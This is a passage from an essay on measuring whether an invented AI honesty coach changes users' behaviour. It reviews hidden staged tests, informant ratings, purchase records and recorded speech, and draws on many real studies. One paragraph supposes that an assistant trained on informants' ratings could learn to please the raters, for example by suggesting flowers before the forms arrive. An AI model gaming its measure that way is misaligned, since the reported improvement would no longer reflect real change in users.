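Berry's percentages mean that 30 of the 38 trained women helped, as did 21 of the 37 others. With one fewer helper in the trained group, a simple comparison would again miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Dolan (2022), in *Practicing even a small amount of mindfulness meditation can boost interracial helping*, reports that trained women were about three times more likely to help. That figure fits a comparison of odds, the number who helped divided by the number who did not. Comparing the percentages instead, trained women were about 1.4 times as likely to help.

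The women also kept a diary of how they treated strangers and acquaintances, for two weeks before the training and two weeks after. In the dissertation, mindfulness training made no difference to the help they recorded. Dolan's report on the published version describes an increase, but only among women who were less mindful to begin with. According to Cal State San Marcos' *Professor Published on Topic of Mindfulness, Interracial Interactions*, Berry finished collecting the data for the published study in 2017, just before he joined that university, so both versions appear to rest on the same trial. When a trial finds no overall effect, a benefit in one subgroup should be confirmed in a new trial before anyone relies on it.

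Together, the three staged experiments make it fairly plausible that meditation increases small acts of help to a stranger. They do not establish by how much, and helping a stranger is quite different from admitting a fault. PsyPost's *Mindfulness meditation reduces prosocial reparative behaviors* (2022) covers research in which meditation made people less inclined to make amends because it reduced their guilt. One of the researchers stresses that this is an exception, and cites an analysis of 31 studies in which meditation usually led to more helping. Even so, a user who feels calmer about a missed deadline might give up his seat more readily but apologise less, so the invented company has to stage a test of the specific virtue it claims to teach.

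### Comparing announced and unannounced tests

Researchers in other fields have measured how much behaviour changes when people know someone is checking. Many air-quality monitors in the United States recorded particle pollution only one day in six, on a schedule known in advance. Using satellite data, the economist Eric Zou found in 2021 that the air was dirtier on days when the monitors were off, though by less than 2% on average. In a Toronto hospital, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues (2014) electronically counted how often staff used hand-hygiene dispensers. Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers out of sight at the same time.

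The difference was tiny for the air monitors, but in the hospital the watched rate was two and a half times the unwatched one. The company therefore has to measure its own correction rather than use one from another field.

In the invented example, the company hires former users three months after their access ends to type up receipts alongside another typist. One total is smudged, and almost everyone copies it wrongly. Later the coordinator writes that a total is wrong and asks whether the user knows how it happened. The user can see from her own copy that the mistake was hers, but the coordinator appears not to know. The company tells a random half of each group beforehand that the job includes a test of how they handle mistakes, and tells the other half nothing.

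| Share who own up | Coached group | Placebo group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test announced | 54% | 45% | 9 points |
| Test not announced | 35% | 30% | 5 points |

The company can then estimate how much of the announced effect is performance:

performance = announced effect − unannounced effect = 9 − 5 = 4 points

Placebo users also behave better when they know about the test, by 15 points, compared with 19 points for coached users. The 15 points are a general effect of being watched, like the one in the Toronto hospital, and are unrelated to coaching. The extra 4 points are an improvement that coaching produces only when people know they are being watched.

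Calling all 4 points performance is slightly unfair to the users, because an announcement can also work as a reminder, which a user who sincerely wants to be honest may need. But by the definition used here, moral growth has to hold when nobody is watching, so the company should not count those points as growth in either case.

The subtraction works only if everything apart from the announcement stays the same. If the announced version were a questionnaire and the unannounced version a staged mistake, the 4 points would reflect both performance and the difference between describing honesty and practising it. Comparing Berry's diary study with earlier ones raises the same problem. His participants recorded about one helpful act every five days, a tenth of the rate in the earlier studies. Those studies asked only about helping, and Berry suggests that their participants may have looked for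 people to help. He hid the helpful acts in a list with pleasant and hostile ones. That may well explain some of the gap, but his participants also had to answer several more questions about every act they ticked, which gave them a good reason to tick fewer.

By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting the 4-point difference also takes more than 18,000 people, about 4,600 in each of the four cells of the table. The 4 points are a difference between two differences, so the random error in all four percentages adds up. Detecting the 5-point unannounced effect takes about 1,380 people in each group, so a smaller company could still run the unannounced test by itself, which would give it the more useful number.

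### Varying what honesty costs

Some of the 5 unannounced points may still come from people who own up in order to look good to the coordinator. According to Mascaro and colleagues, the social psychologist Daniel Batson dealt with this problem by designing situations in which neither a wish for recognition nor a fear of punishment could explain why someone helped.

In an experiment on moral hypocrisy published in 1997, Batson and his colleagues asked each of 20 participants to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant, who would believe that chance had decided. One task gave the chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The researchers mentioned that many people thought flipping a coin was the fairest method, and left a coin in the room. Ten participants flipped it, and nine of them gave themselves the better task, as did nine of the ten who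 did not flip it. If all ten who flipped the coin had followed a fair result, the probability of nine or more getting the better task would have been about 1%.

Most participants who flipped the coin ignored the result or flipped again. Anyone who recorded only whether participants used the coin would have concluded that half of them were fair. An in-product score has the same weakness, because it records only whether a user says they were at fault.

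In a later experiment, Batson's group put some participants in front of a mirror. Of those who flipped the coin there, half gave themselves the better task, as expected with a fair coin. The mirror presumably made it harder for them to overlook what they were doing. An assistant that asks "Was any of this yours?" may work like a mirror, and its effect may also depend on its presence.

The invented company can look for motives by varying who will know about an admission and what it costs. In some versions of the receipts test, the user replies to the coordinator by name. In others she can correct the total through an anonymous form, and the company counts corrections for each group without learning who made them. Owning up costs nothing in half of the versions and $5 of the fee in the rest. The company might find these effects of coaching:

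| Effect of coaching on owning up | No cost | Costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator knows who owned up | 8 points | 6 points |
| Anonymous correction | 4 points | 2 points |

The average is still 5 points, but the effect shrinks by 4 points when nobody will know who was honest, and by another 2 when honesty also costs money. The remaining 2 points are the best evidence that people are honest for fitting reasons, because neither reputation nor convenience explains them. They are also the hardest to detect, and detecting them would take more than 8,000 people per group.

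Even a test the user does not know about cannot establish their reasons for acting. A user who pays $5 to correct an anonymous form may do so out of honesty or to relieve guilt. Someone who admits a mistake only when others can see it is not always showing off, since one purpose of admitting it is to let the colleague who was blamed know.

Visibility does not always push behaviour in the expected direction either. In *Promoting Prosocial Responsiveness across Racial Divides*, a student project from 2016, researchers gave people a mindfulness exercise and then had them watch someone being left out of an online ball game. One study showed the players' photographs, and another showed only their first names. The exercise increased passes to the excluded player only in the study with names. The researchers guess that being less identifiable made the difference, but they compared two separate studies,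 so the result is only a hint.

### Follow-ups that look like unrelated studies

In their guide to experiments that give people information, the economists Ingar Haaland, Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart recommend a cheaper way to conceal a test than using actors or staged mistakes. Some weeks after the experiment, researchers invite the same people to what looks like a different study, with its own title, layout and consent form. They place the question that matters among questions on other topics. Participants who do not connect the two studies cannot adjust their answers to suit the first one.

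For the invented company, this might be a university survey of working life. Between questions about commuting and office noise, it would ask people to describe the last thing that went wrong at work and what they told their manager. Daniel would have no particular reason to think of his old coach. Coached and placebo users would get the same survey, and behaviour put on for the test would explain less of the difference between their answers than it would on the company's own form.

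A disguised survey hides who is asking and why, but the answers are still unchecked descriptions of conduct. They would still contain some distortion, because coached users are better practised at describing their mistakes. These users may also remember more of their mistakes, because the assistant trained them to notice. Disguised surveys suit beliefs and attitudes better than behaviour.

The disguise also depends on having a third party send the invitation, because users would see the connection at once if it came from the company's own mailing list. A survey firm that already sends its members many unrelated questionnaires can hide the connection better, but the company would then have to recruit its trial participants through such a firm from the start.

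### One event and one person

A company shouldn't tell individual users how they did on these tests, because one yes-or-no event is a very poor measure of a person. Suppose half of all users own up on 60% of occasions and the other half on 40%. If a user owns up in the receipts test, the chance that she belongs to the more honest half rises from 50% to just 60%.

Circumstances also affect whether people help. In Berry's waiting room, before any training, women who were using a phone or other device were much less likely to help. Some of them may not have noticed the person on crutches. Randomisation balances such accidents across large groups, but a single user can still fail the test because they happened to be reading a message.

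The same limit applies to people who pass. Of the 27 meditators in the Headspace trial, ten gave up their seat. About 14% of the 27, or roughly four, would presumably have done so without any training. If meditation did not put anyone off helping, it made the difference for about six of the ten, but nobody can say which six. Batson could not have identified a cheat among his nine winning coin-flippers either, since any one of them might have won fairly.

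### How the secret gets out

The design depends on users not recognising the test, and even a few who do can invalidate the result. If 5% of the coached users realise the receipts are a test and own up only for that reason, and no placebo users do, the entire 5-point effect is behaviour put on for the test.

Researchers usually ask participants afterwards whether they suspected anything. Berry removed the later results of two of his 79 participants after such questions, and the 2013 waiting-room experiment excluded one person. The method works less well in tests of honesty. A user who has just earned credit for owning up has little reason to mention that he saw the test coming. Removing those who do admit it also creates a bias. Coaching makes people alert to this kind of situation, so the company would remove more people from the coached group than from the other.

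Participants can also warn each other. Lim and colleagues protected their study by delaying the explanation, but it had only 69 students and three weeks of training. With a commercial product, one forum post asking whether anyone else got the receipts job could alert thousands of users to the test. Running all the tests within a few days would help, as would hiring people who don't know each other.

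Even if nobody talks about a scene, it stops working on people who have already been through it. Someone who has met the woman on crutches once will be suspicious the next time, which is why Berry prepared a second scene. A company that wants to test each new version of its assistant needs a steady supply of new scenes, and no two are equally hard. If 35% of coached users own up over the receipts in spring and 45% over a misdirected parcel in autumn, the parcel may have been easier to own up to. Only a comparison with placebo users in the same scene can rule that out.

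Users can also ask for advice during the test. A typist who gets the coordinator's message can paste it into the assistant and ask how to reply, and the company would then be measuring the assistant's honesty instead of hers. Waiting until access has ended only partly prevents this, since any general chatbot will answer the same question. A telephone call leaves less time to consult a chatbot than a written message does. The two-minute waiting-room test left very little time, but it needed three actors for each participant, and a trial with two groups of 1,380 people would need 2,760 such performances.

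The company can also distort the result. Developers who know about the receipts can have the assistant rehearse similar cases with users, and managers can pilot several scenes and choose the one in which coached users do best. An outside body could prevent most of this by designing the scene, keeping it secret from the developers and committing in advance to reporting the result. Mascaro and colleagues warn that a staged scene may still bring out more kindness than people show in familiar surroundings. It is probably easier to confess a typing error to a coordinator you don't know than to tell your manager that you let a colleague take the blame.

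### Being observed without knowing when

The students in the Headspace trial had consented to a study of mind training, but they did not know that researchers would record whether they gave up their seats to a woman on crutches. Most of them probably minded very little when they learned this by email. A record that a user let another typist take the blame for her own mistake is more serious, and she would be more hurt to learn that the other typist never existed. The company would also have to deceive people it had spent three months coaching to be honest.

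Whoever runs a hidden test can limit the harm it does by keeping only the number of people in each group who admitted a mistake, and deleting the names once the count is complete. Records kept for other reasons, such as purchases, require no deception, but few of them show whether someone admitted a mistake.

The company could instead warn users at sign-up that it may test them at some point in the following year. That would be more open, but the test would then be partly announced, because users would have a reason to treat any odd event as the test. They would also have to wonder all year whether a stranger who needs their help is an actor.

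## Ratings by people who know the user

Informants are people who know the user and rate her conduct, such as her partner, friends and colleagues. They see her on hundreds of unstaged occasions, whereas a staged test records her behaviour on only one, and the company can question them without deceiving anyone. The invented company could ask informants how readily each user admits mistakes, once before the coaching starts and again three months after access ends.

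People who know Ruth and Daniel could distinguish between them, even though their in-product scores are the same. Ruth's colleague can report that she took the blame for the missed deadline, and Ines's colleague can report the same about Ines. Daniel's colleague has no admission to report and may not know that Daniel was at fault.

### What informants see and what they miss

In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed a model of which traits people judge better in themselves than their acquaintances do, and which they judge worse. People know more about their own thoughts and feelings, which helps them judge inner traits such as anxiety. But they have a reason to flatter themselves about traits that are clearly good or bad to have, so acquaintances judge those traits better if they show in behaviour. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's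 Overall Moral Goodness*, add that people may give themselves credit for good intentions, while acquaintances have to rely on what they can see.

Sun (2021), in *Personality Evaluated*, describes a study that compared how 217 people thought they had behaved with how observers rated audio recordings of them. When people thought they were being kind, the observers did not necessarily agree. PsyPost's *Friends tend to agree on their best but not their worst personality* (2022) covers research in which people tended to name emotional instability as their own worst trait, while their friends pointed to how they treated others. Dong, Kupfer and colleagues (2022) report in *Being good to look good* that people who claim a strong moral character also tend to judge others harshly and play down their own transgressions.

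Informants also see only part of a user's life. A colleague sees him at work and a partner sees him at home, but neither sees his motives. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that dishonesty is harder to spot than a lack of compassion, because the observer has to know the truth and recognise that someone is misrepresenting it. Willingness to admit mistakes is hard to rate for a similar reason, since an informant doesn't know about the mistakes a user successfully hid.

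These ratings can make an improved user look worse. Suppose a woman used to hide most of her errors and now reports two a month to her manager. The manager learns of more errors than before and may rate her as careless, or even as less trustworthy. Sun and Schwitzgebel call this reversal a rating inversion, and suggest that people who are open about their failings may get lower ratings than people who conceal them.

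The company can reduce this risk by asking informants about events instead of character. For example, it could ask, "In the past month, has the user told you about a mistake you didn't already know about?" The woman's manager would answer yes, whatever he thought of her work.

### How well informants agree

If informants can see a person's character, two people who rate the same person should agree to some extent. Helzer, Furr and colleagues, in *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, tested this with 173 students and local residents and 493 of their friends, relatives and other acquaintances. Two informants' ratings of someone's overall moral character correlated at 0.24, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. The correlation was highest for temperance, at 0.35, and lowest for honesty, at 0.09, so one informant's rating of a person's honesty barely predicted another's.

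Two people who rate the same user differently may both be right. A man may be honest with his wife and evasive with his manager, and the average of their ratings would then describe him better than either rating alone. But raters' own biases also affect their ratings. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports that people who knew each other well judged each other's moral character with reasonable accuracy, but also tended to assume the other person was like themselves.

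People's own ratings agreed somewhat better with an informant's, with a correlation of 0.36 for overall moral character. In *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, the correlation was 0.29 for corrigibility. Corrigibility is roughly how well someone takes correction, which is close to what the invented assistant teaches.

Pringle, Sun and Carlson, in *What is the moral person like*, divide such ratings into three components: what a person and their informants both see, what only the person sees, and what only the informants see. According to PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self view reputation and shared perceptions*, people who saw themselves as moral, and whose informants agreed, were more likely to be generous in a game where players contribute to a common pot. This is some evidence that shared impressions reflect conduct. The invented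 company should therefore be wary if its coaching raises users' opinions of themselves but informants notice no change.

### The PEACH trial

The main trial of a chatbot coach to use ratings from people who know the user tested PEACH, a smartphone app for people who want to change their personality. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which enrolled 1,523 people. Participants chose one of five broad traits to increase or decrease, but could not choose to become more emotionally unstable. For three months a chatbot gave them information, encouragement and small tasks, such as tidying part of their flat every day. A randomly chosen comparison group waited a month before starting.

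The coached participants reported more change than those who were waiting. Friends, relatives and partners also rated participants' personalities. In standard deviations, the changes in the chosen traits were:

| Participant's goal | Change the participants reported | Change the observers reported |
|---|---|---|
| To increase a trait | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| To decrease a trait | −0.58 | −0.22 (not significant) |

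Among people who wanted to increase a trait, observers reported about two thirds as much change as the participants did. The changes were still present in both sets of ratings three months after the coaching ended.

Friends' ratings are useful because participants had several reasons to overstate their progress that their friends did not share. For three months, participants had worked every day on a goal they had chosen themselves, while the app displayed how close they were to reaching it.

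However, the observers' result does not come from a randomised comparison. The trial's protocol, *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018), scheduled observer ratings before the coaching, after it and three months later, but not at the end of the waiting-list group's month of waiting. The 0.35 figure is therefore a change over time, with no ratings from an uncoached group to show what observers would have reported anyway.

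Many participants also dropped out. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, report that only 552 of the 1,523 completed the questionnaire at the end of the coaching, so worst-case bounds for the missing data would be too wide to be useful. They had usable observer ratings for 342 people. Those who stayed had been more conscientious from the start, by 0.15 standard deviations in their own ratings and 0.29 in their observers', so the observers' ratings separated finishers from dropouts more clearly. Allemand, Olaru and colleagues (2024), in *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote*, mention a later follow-up in which the changes appeared to last a year, but attrition was a problem there as well.

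### Why observers noticed less

University of Zurich's *Smartphone App to Change Your Personality* attributes the weak result for decreases to the goals people chose. Most people who wanted to decrease a trait wanted to be less emotionally vulnerable, an inner change that is hard to see from outside. Vazire's model would predict the same.

Olaru and colleagues' data suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Before the coaching, participants who wanted to become calmer rated their own anxiety 1.20 standard deviations higher than the other participants rated theirs. Their observers put the difference at 0.99, so friends could evidently tell who was anxious. Participants later reported that their anxiety had fallen by 0.57, but observers' ratings fell by only 0.22, which was not statistically significant. The sample may have been too small to detect a change, or friends may have been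 slow to revise an opinion they had held for years.

Olaru and colleagues favour a similar explanation. The observers rated their closeness to the participant at 6.24 out of 7 on average, and some had known the participant all their lives, so they may have taken three months of new behaviour for a passing phase. Participants may also have changed mostly when observers were not there. For example, someone who has become more organised at work may be no tidier at his parents' house.

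When the researchers split the traits into narrower parts, participants and observers reported different changes. People who wanted to be more extraverted reported a large increase of 0.89 in sociability but no significant increase in assertiveness. Their observers reported no significant change in sociability but an increase of 0.40 in assertiveness by the follow-up. This was the only significant change observers reported across nine narrow traits at two points in time, and chance alone would produce about one.

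Even a clear result would not have shown moral growth, because personality traits are not virtues. Agreeableness, which includes being considerate, is probably the closest of the five to a virtue. Bownds (2021), in *Changing basic personality traits with a smartphone App*, quotes figures from the paper showing that 6.4% of participants wanted to become less agreeable and only 4.1% wanted to become more agreeable. Some of the 6.4% may have needed to learn to say no, but a coach that helped them all succeed could have made some of them harder to live with. Among participants who wanted to be more conscientious, productiveness rose by 0.64 in their own ratings, but responsibility, the most obviously moral part of the trait, did not rise significantly.

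### Who chooses the informants and what they know

PEACH participants picked their own observers and sent them the questionnaire link. Daniel Leising and colleagues found in 2010 that people who pick their own informants tend to choose ones who think well of them. Sun and Schwitzgebel, who report that finding, also cite evidence that informants tend to rate people even more favourably than those people rate themselves.

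A friendly rater's leniency matters less if the company measures change. A friend who adds a point out of kindness will probably add it both before and after the coaching, so the extra point cancels out. But leniency would hide growth near the top of the scale. If the friend starts by giving the user 4.8 out of 5, he can raise her rating by only 0.2, however much she improves.

Informants' leniency creates a false effect when coaching changes whom users choose to rate them. After three months of learning to be candid about their faults, coached users might pick people they had recently apologised to, while placebo users might pick whoever came to mind. The company can prevent this by having all users name their informants before it assigns the groups, and by using the same informants each time.

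Sun and Schwitzgebel cite research in which informants were more accurate when they knew the person well and less accurate when they liked the person. The ideal informant would know the user well without being especially fond of him, but such people are rare. Sun and Schwitzgebel recommend asking informants from different parts of the user's life, such as a friend, a partner and a coworker, and using the same mix for every user. Olaru and colleagues suggest asking people who see the user often but have not known him long, because they have less of an old impression to revise. A colleague who joined the user's team last year may therefore be a better choice than his mother.

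Informants should not know which group the user is in, but in PEACH they may well have known about the coaching. During the first week, the app asked participants to tell one to three friends or relatives about their goal and keep them informed. The observers were also friends, relatives and partners, so many were probably the same people. A friend who has heard for weeks that someone is becoming more outgoing may look for signs of it, or give a higher rating to be encouraging. But if that fully explained the ratings, we might expect observers to have also reported clearer decreases in traits that participants wanted to reduce, since those participants got the same advice.

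A placebo assistant makes it easier to keep informants from knowing which group a user is in. Users in both groups can truthfully tell their friends that they are trying an app for dealing with conflicts. At the end, the company can ask informants to guess the user's group. If 70% guess correctly, the users may have revealed their group, or the informants may have noticed a real improvement, so the company should also ask informants why they guessed as they did.

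### How many informants a user needs

Suppose that 30% of the variation in single informants' ratings reflects something about the users that informants agree on, and the other 70% comes from each informant's own slant and circumstances. One informant's reliability is then r = 0.30. Averaging the ratings of k informants leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the variation from individual slants by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

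R = r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The second version is the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives 0.90 ÷ 1.60 = 0.56 for three informants. The first row of the table uses the illustrative 0.30, and the other rows use the correlations between informants that Helzer and colleagues found.

| Trait | One informant | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
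| Overall moral character | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Temperance | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Honesty | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

For honesty, it would take 13 informants to reach the 0.56 that three informants provide in the illustration. Few users could supply that many. Helzer and colleagues let people nominate up to eight or nine informants but ended up with a median of two usable ones per person.

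When comparing groups, the company can make up for less reliable ratings by including more users. Random slants shrink the measured difference to the true difference multiplied by √R. If coaching raises users' shared reputation for owning up by 0.30 standard deviations, the measured difference will be about 0.30 × √0.56 ≈ 0.23 with three informants per user and about 0.16 with one. For an outcome in standard deviations, the earlier sample-size formula becomes n = 15.7/d². The company would therefore need about 310 users in each group with three informants per user, or about 580 with one. Using three informants per user requires far fewer users but more informants overall, 1,860 instead of 1,160.

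Like a single staged test, the ratings are a poor measure of an individual user. Their reliability is 0.56, so 44% of the variation between users' average scores still comes from who happened to rate them.

The formula also assumes that the informants' errors are independent. If a user tells all three friends about the course, they may all give her an extra point for trying, and averaging will not remove it. If only some users tell their friends, the friends' ratings will agree more closely, so the measure will look more reliable although it has become less accurate.

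### Behaving well in front of the raters

Once Daniel knows that his wife will rate him, he can start apologising to her while still letting colleagues take the blame. She would accurately report the improvement she had seen, but she does not see how he treats his colleagues, and no informant can report on what he does when nobody is watching.

The company could ask each user to name eight people and then secretly choose three at random. Daniel would have to own up to mistakes to all eight for months to be sure of a good rating. Most people would find that tiring unless they had some other reason to do it, although he could still stop once the last form was in. He could also often confess trivial mistakes, such as forgetting to buy milk, because these still count as mistakes his wife did not know about. The company could detect this by asking informants to describe the mistake, but it would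 then be collecting accounts of users' wrongdoing from other people.

Some gaming could come from good coaching. PEACH recommended telling a friend about a goal because this can help a person keep to it. The invented assistant might give the same advice, which could raise the ratings both by helping users change and by telling their informants what to look for. If developers trained the assistant on informants' ratings, it could learn to recommend whatever pleases the raters, such as giving them flowers in the week before they receive the form.

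### What the ratings cost in privacy

An informant learns from the first message that the user is being assessed, and probably that she has sought help with her character. A user may be happy to tell her sister this but not her manager, whose opinion affects her pay. If she leaves the manager out, the assessment will lack a rating from the person who sees how she handles mistakes at work.

The company also acquires a list of who is close to whom and what they think of each other. Informants need to consent to this themselves, and even those who agree may not be frank. Sun and Schwitzgebel note that informants may worry that the person will find out what they said, even when promised confidentiality, and may feel that judging a friend's morals is mean. Those who think worst of the user may be the least likely to reply.

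Their worry is reasonable if the company shows users their ratings. If a user has three informants and sees his average drop sharply after a quarrel with his wife, he will have a good idea who lowered it. As with the hidden tests, the company can avoid this by keeping only the result for each group.

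## Behaviour recorded outside the product

Informants can report only what they notice, remember and are willing to pass on. But some conduct leaves a record kept for an unrelated reason, such as a receipt or a list of donations. If researchers randomly assign people to coaching and can link them to these records, they can compare the coached and uncoached groups without asking anyone for descriptions or ratings. Researchers can also sample daily life themselves, for instance with a small sound recorder.

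### Lunches after an ethics class

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) tested whether teaching students about the ethics of eating meat changed the food they bought. The researchers chose meat partly because meat purchases are easy to count. A student who has decided to eat less meat faces a clear choice at every meal, and the till records what she buys. Honesty is harder to measure, and people can often find excuses for being dishonest.

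The trial took place in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. For one week, about half of the discussion groups read and debated an article against eating factory-farmed meat, and their students could also watch a short film. The other groups did the same with an article arguing that people should give to charity instead of buying luxuries. About a week later, 43% of students from the meat groups agreed in an anonymous questionnaire that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

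Many students paid for campus food with their student cards. One database held the card number for each payment, and another listed the items sold. A programmer who did not know which topic each student had studied matched the records by place, price and time. The matched records covered 13,642 purchases by 495 students. The researchers expected purchases of at least $4.99 to be the most informative, a limit they had chosen from menu prices to exclude small snacks.

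In the follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) taught meat ethics to 730 students in three classes in 2019. They had card data for 113 of them and compared those students with 226 who were not enrolled in the classes.

| Share of larger purchases containing meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 trial, meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
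| 2020 trial, charity | 52% | 52% |
| Follow-up, meat ethics | 51% | 42% |
| Follow-up, students not enrolled | 52% | 53% |

Among the researchers, Cokelet and Singer had expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change, so it would be hard to argue that the whole team simply found what it was looking for.

Assignment in the 2020 trial was only partly random. In the spring, the researchers released places in paired groups a few at a time, so that chance largely decided who went where, but they could not do this in the autumn. The teaching assistants also chose their topics, and everyone who taught meat ethics was a vegetarian. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% with one teaching assistant to 59% with another. The researchers adjusted for repeated purchases by the same student but not for students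 sharing a teacher, so the result is probably less certain than they reported.

The follow-up used teaching assistants with different diets, and meat purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the assistant was a vegetarian. In groups that watched the film in class, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 37%. In the other groups it fell from 50% to 47%, which could easily be due to chance, although their decline across purchases of all sizes was barely statistically significant. The comparison group, made up of students who were not enrolled, was not randomly assigned.

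A second measure in the 2020 trial showed no effect. Students got a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant without knowing it was part of an experiment. Only a third used it, and 90% of those in each group bought something with meat. This result only weakly contradicts the card data, because the same change in the odds of buying meat would have lowered the voucher figure by only about 3 percentage points, which this test was too small to detect.

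### Why the students had little reason to perform

The card data were hard to game because buying lunch was routine and students in the 2020 trial had no reason to connect it with a philosophy class. Nobody told them that researchers would examine their purchases. A student who wanted to please her teacher could do so more easily in the discussion or questionnaire than by giving up a hamburger two weeks later.

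The measurement was less well hidden in the follow-up. At the end of the discussion, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and the form said that the research concerned students' opinions and food choices. The form did not mention card purchases, but a suspicious student could have guessed that someone might look at them.

Routine records also reduce the need to follow up with people for answers, but only if people keep producing the records. The 2020 trial had food purchases for just over half of the eligible students in the three classes with usable records. Only 277 students had larger purchases on record both before and after the discussion. Students who ate elsewhere or had spent their dining money by December were missing from the data, as they would be if they had ignored a survey.

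### A climate talk and three years of meals

A trial at Occidental College in California had more complete records. Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, randomly assigned ten economics classes to a talk on how meat affects the climate and health, or to one on another topic. They followed 213 students from October 2017 to May 2020, using records of more than 103,000 meals from the college dining halls.

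Before the talk, 59% of meals contained meat in the group that would hear it and 66% in the comparison group. Because the groups started at different levels, the researchers compared how much each one changed. After some statistical adjustments, they estimated that the talk reduced the share of meals containing meat by 5.6 percentage points over the whole period. The 95% confidence interval, allowing for similarities between students in the same class, ran from about 2 to 9 points.

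The estimated effect was 4.6 points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third, but some students had graduated in the meantime. Among the 145 who bought meals in all three years, the effects were 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points. Much of the apparent growth therefore came from changes in who was still at the college, rather than from students becoming more committed.

Accounts of the first year differ. Schwitzgebel and colleagues, describing an earlier paper on the same trial, write that meat purchases in the group that heard the talk had slowly returned to about their original level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet* reports that the effect was stronger in the first semester but remained statistically significant over the full academic year. Both accounts are compatible with an effect that shrank during the year. But the later estimates show no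 continuing decline, and with only ten classes, some of the change from year to year may be chance.

A lasting change in diet also may not reflect moral growth. The talk spent 25 minutes on the climate and 20 on health, so some students may have eaten less meat to protect their own hearts. They also received a list of plant-based meals sold in the dining halls the researchers were monitoring, so some of the effect may come from knowing what to order.

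### What people say and what they buy

In the 2020 trial, students' stated views correlated only weakly with their purchase records. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical had a correlation of −0.13 with the share of a student's larger purchases that contained meat. Even for agreement with "I plan to choose" alternatives when they were available, the correlation was −0.22.

Scattered receipts are a noisy measure of a diet, so the true connection is probably stronger. But noise cannot easily explain one result from the follow-up. Some students agreed to eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for at least a month. Afterwards, 32% of their larger purchases contained meat, compared with 47% among students who had not agreed. Their stated intention helped predict what they bought, but anyone who took it literally would have greatly overestimated the change. Jalil and colleagues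 likewise found that students who called themselves vegetarians occasionally bought meat.

Professional ethicists show a similar gap. In a series of studies, Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust compared professors who specialise in ethics with other professors. According to a summary by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the ethicists behaved no better on any of a wide range of measures, including giving to charity, answering students' emails, stealing library books, littering and staying in touch with their mothers. Philosophy professors were much more likely than professors in other fields to say that eating meat is wrong, but reported eating it about as often.

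These comparisons have weaknesses. Professors reported their own meat-eating, so that result only compares one thing they said with another, and none of the comparisons can show how the ethicists would have behaved if they had studied another subject. Any change in their behaviour may also have happened when they were students, or they may be following their colleagues' habits. But the studies show that a person can become expert at moral reasoning without behaving noticeably better than other people. The invented assistant gives its users three months of practice at moral reasoning, so their growing skill at discussing their faults is weak evidence of what they do about them.

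Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only four direct studies of whether ethics teaching changes behaviour, two on honesty in the laboratory and two on donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect. The later results on eating meat are more encouraging, but they cover only one topic, and many students in southern California may already have been ready to change.

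### Sound clips from daily life

People often admit mistakes aloud but seldom leave a record of doing so. The Electronically Activated Recorder, or EAR, is a small device that a person wears during the day and that records for short periods automatically. *The Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* (2001) describes the first version, which recorded 30 seconds every 12 minutes for two to four days. Researchers then listen to the clips and count what they hear.

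In *Eavesdropping on Character*, Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015) used recordings from 186 people to find out whether a person's everyday moral behaviour is stable. The participants were arthritis patients, adults in a meditation trial, and women with breast cancer and their partners. They knew that researchers would code a broad range of daily behaviours, but nobody specifically mentioned moral ones. Three coders listened to each clip in which the participant spoke and coded it for 14 behaviours, such as apologising, thanking, criticising and blaming.

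The first two groups, totalling 84 people, wore the recorder on two weekends, either four or about ten weeks apart. The correlation between the weekends averaged about 0.5 across the 14 behaviours, so people who did more of something on one weekend tended to do more of it on the other. The behaviours were, on average, at least as stable as the people's use of morally neutral words such as "the". But stability varied widely between behaviours. Among the 73 adults in the meditation trial, the correlation was 0.83 for offering help, 0.05 for showing gratitude and 0.01 for bragging.

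If weekends differ only by chance, the Spearman–Brown formula used for informants gives a reliability of 0.67 for two weekends when a behaviour's correlation between weekends is 0.5. Gratitude, with a correlation of 0.05, would need 38 weekends to reach the same reliability.

Apologising is the behaviour closest to what the invented assistant teaches. Coders agreed almost perfectly on when it occurred, and in the meditation trial its correlation between weekends was 0.84. But apologies appeared in an average of 2.5% of clips, with a standard deviation of 6.1, which suggests that a few people apologised often and most hardly at all. The high correlation may largely reflect those few. Across all three groups, apologies appeared in 1.6% of clips, or fewer than two of the roughly 100 clips per person. A trial using this measure would need many people or many more weekends.

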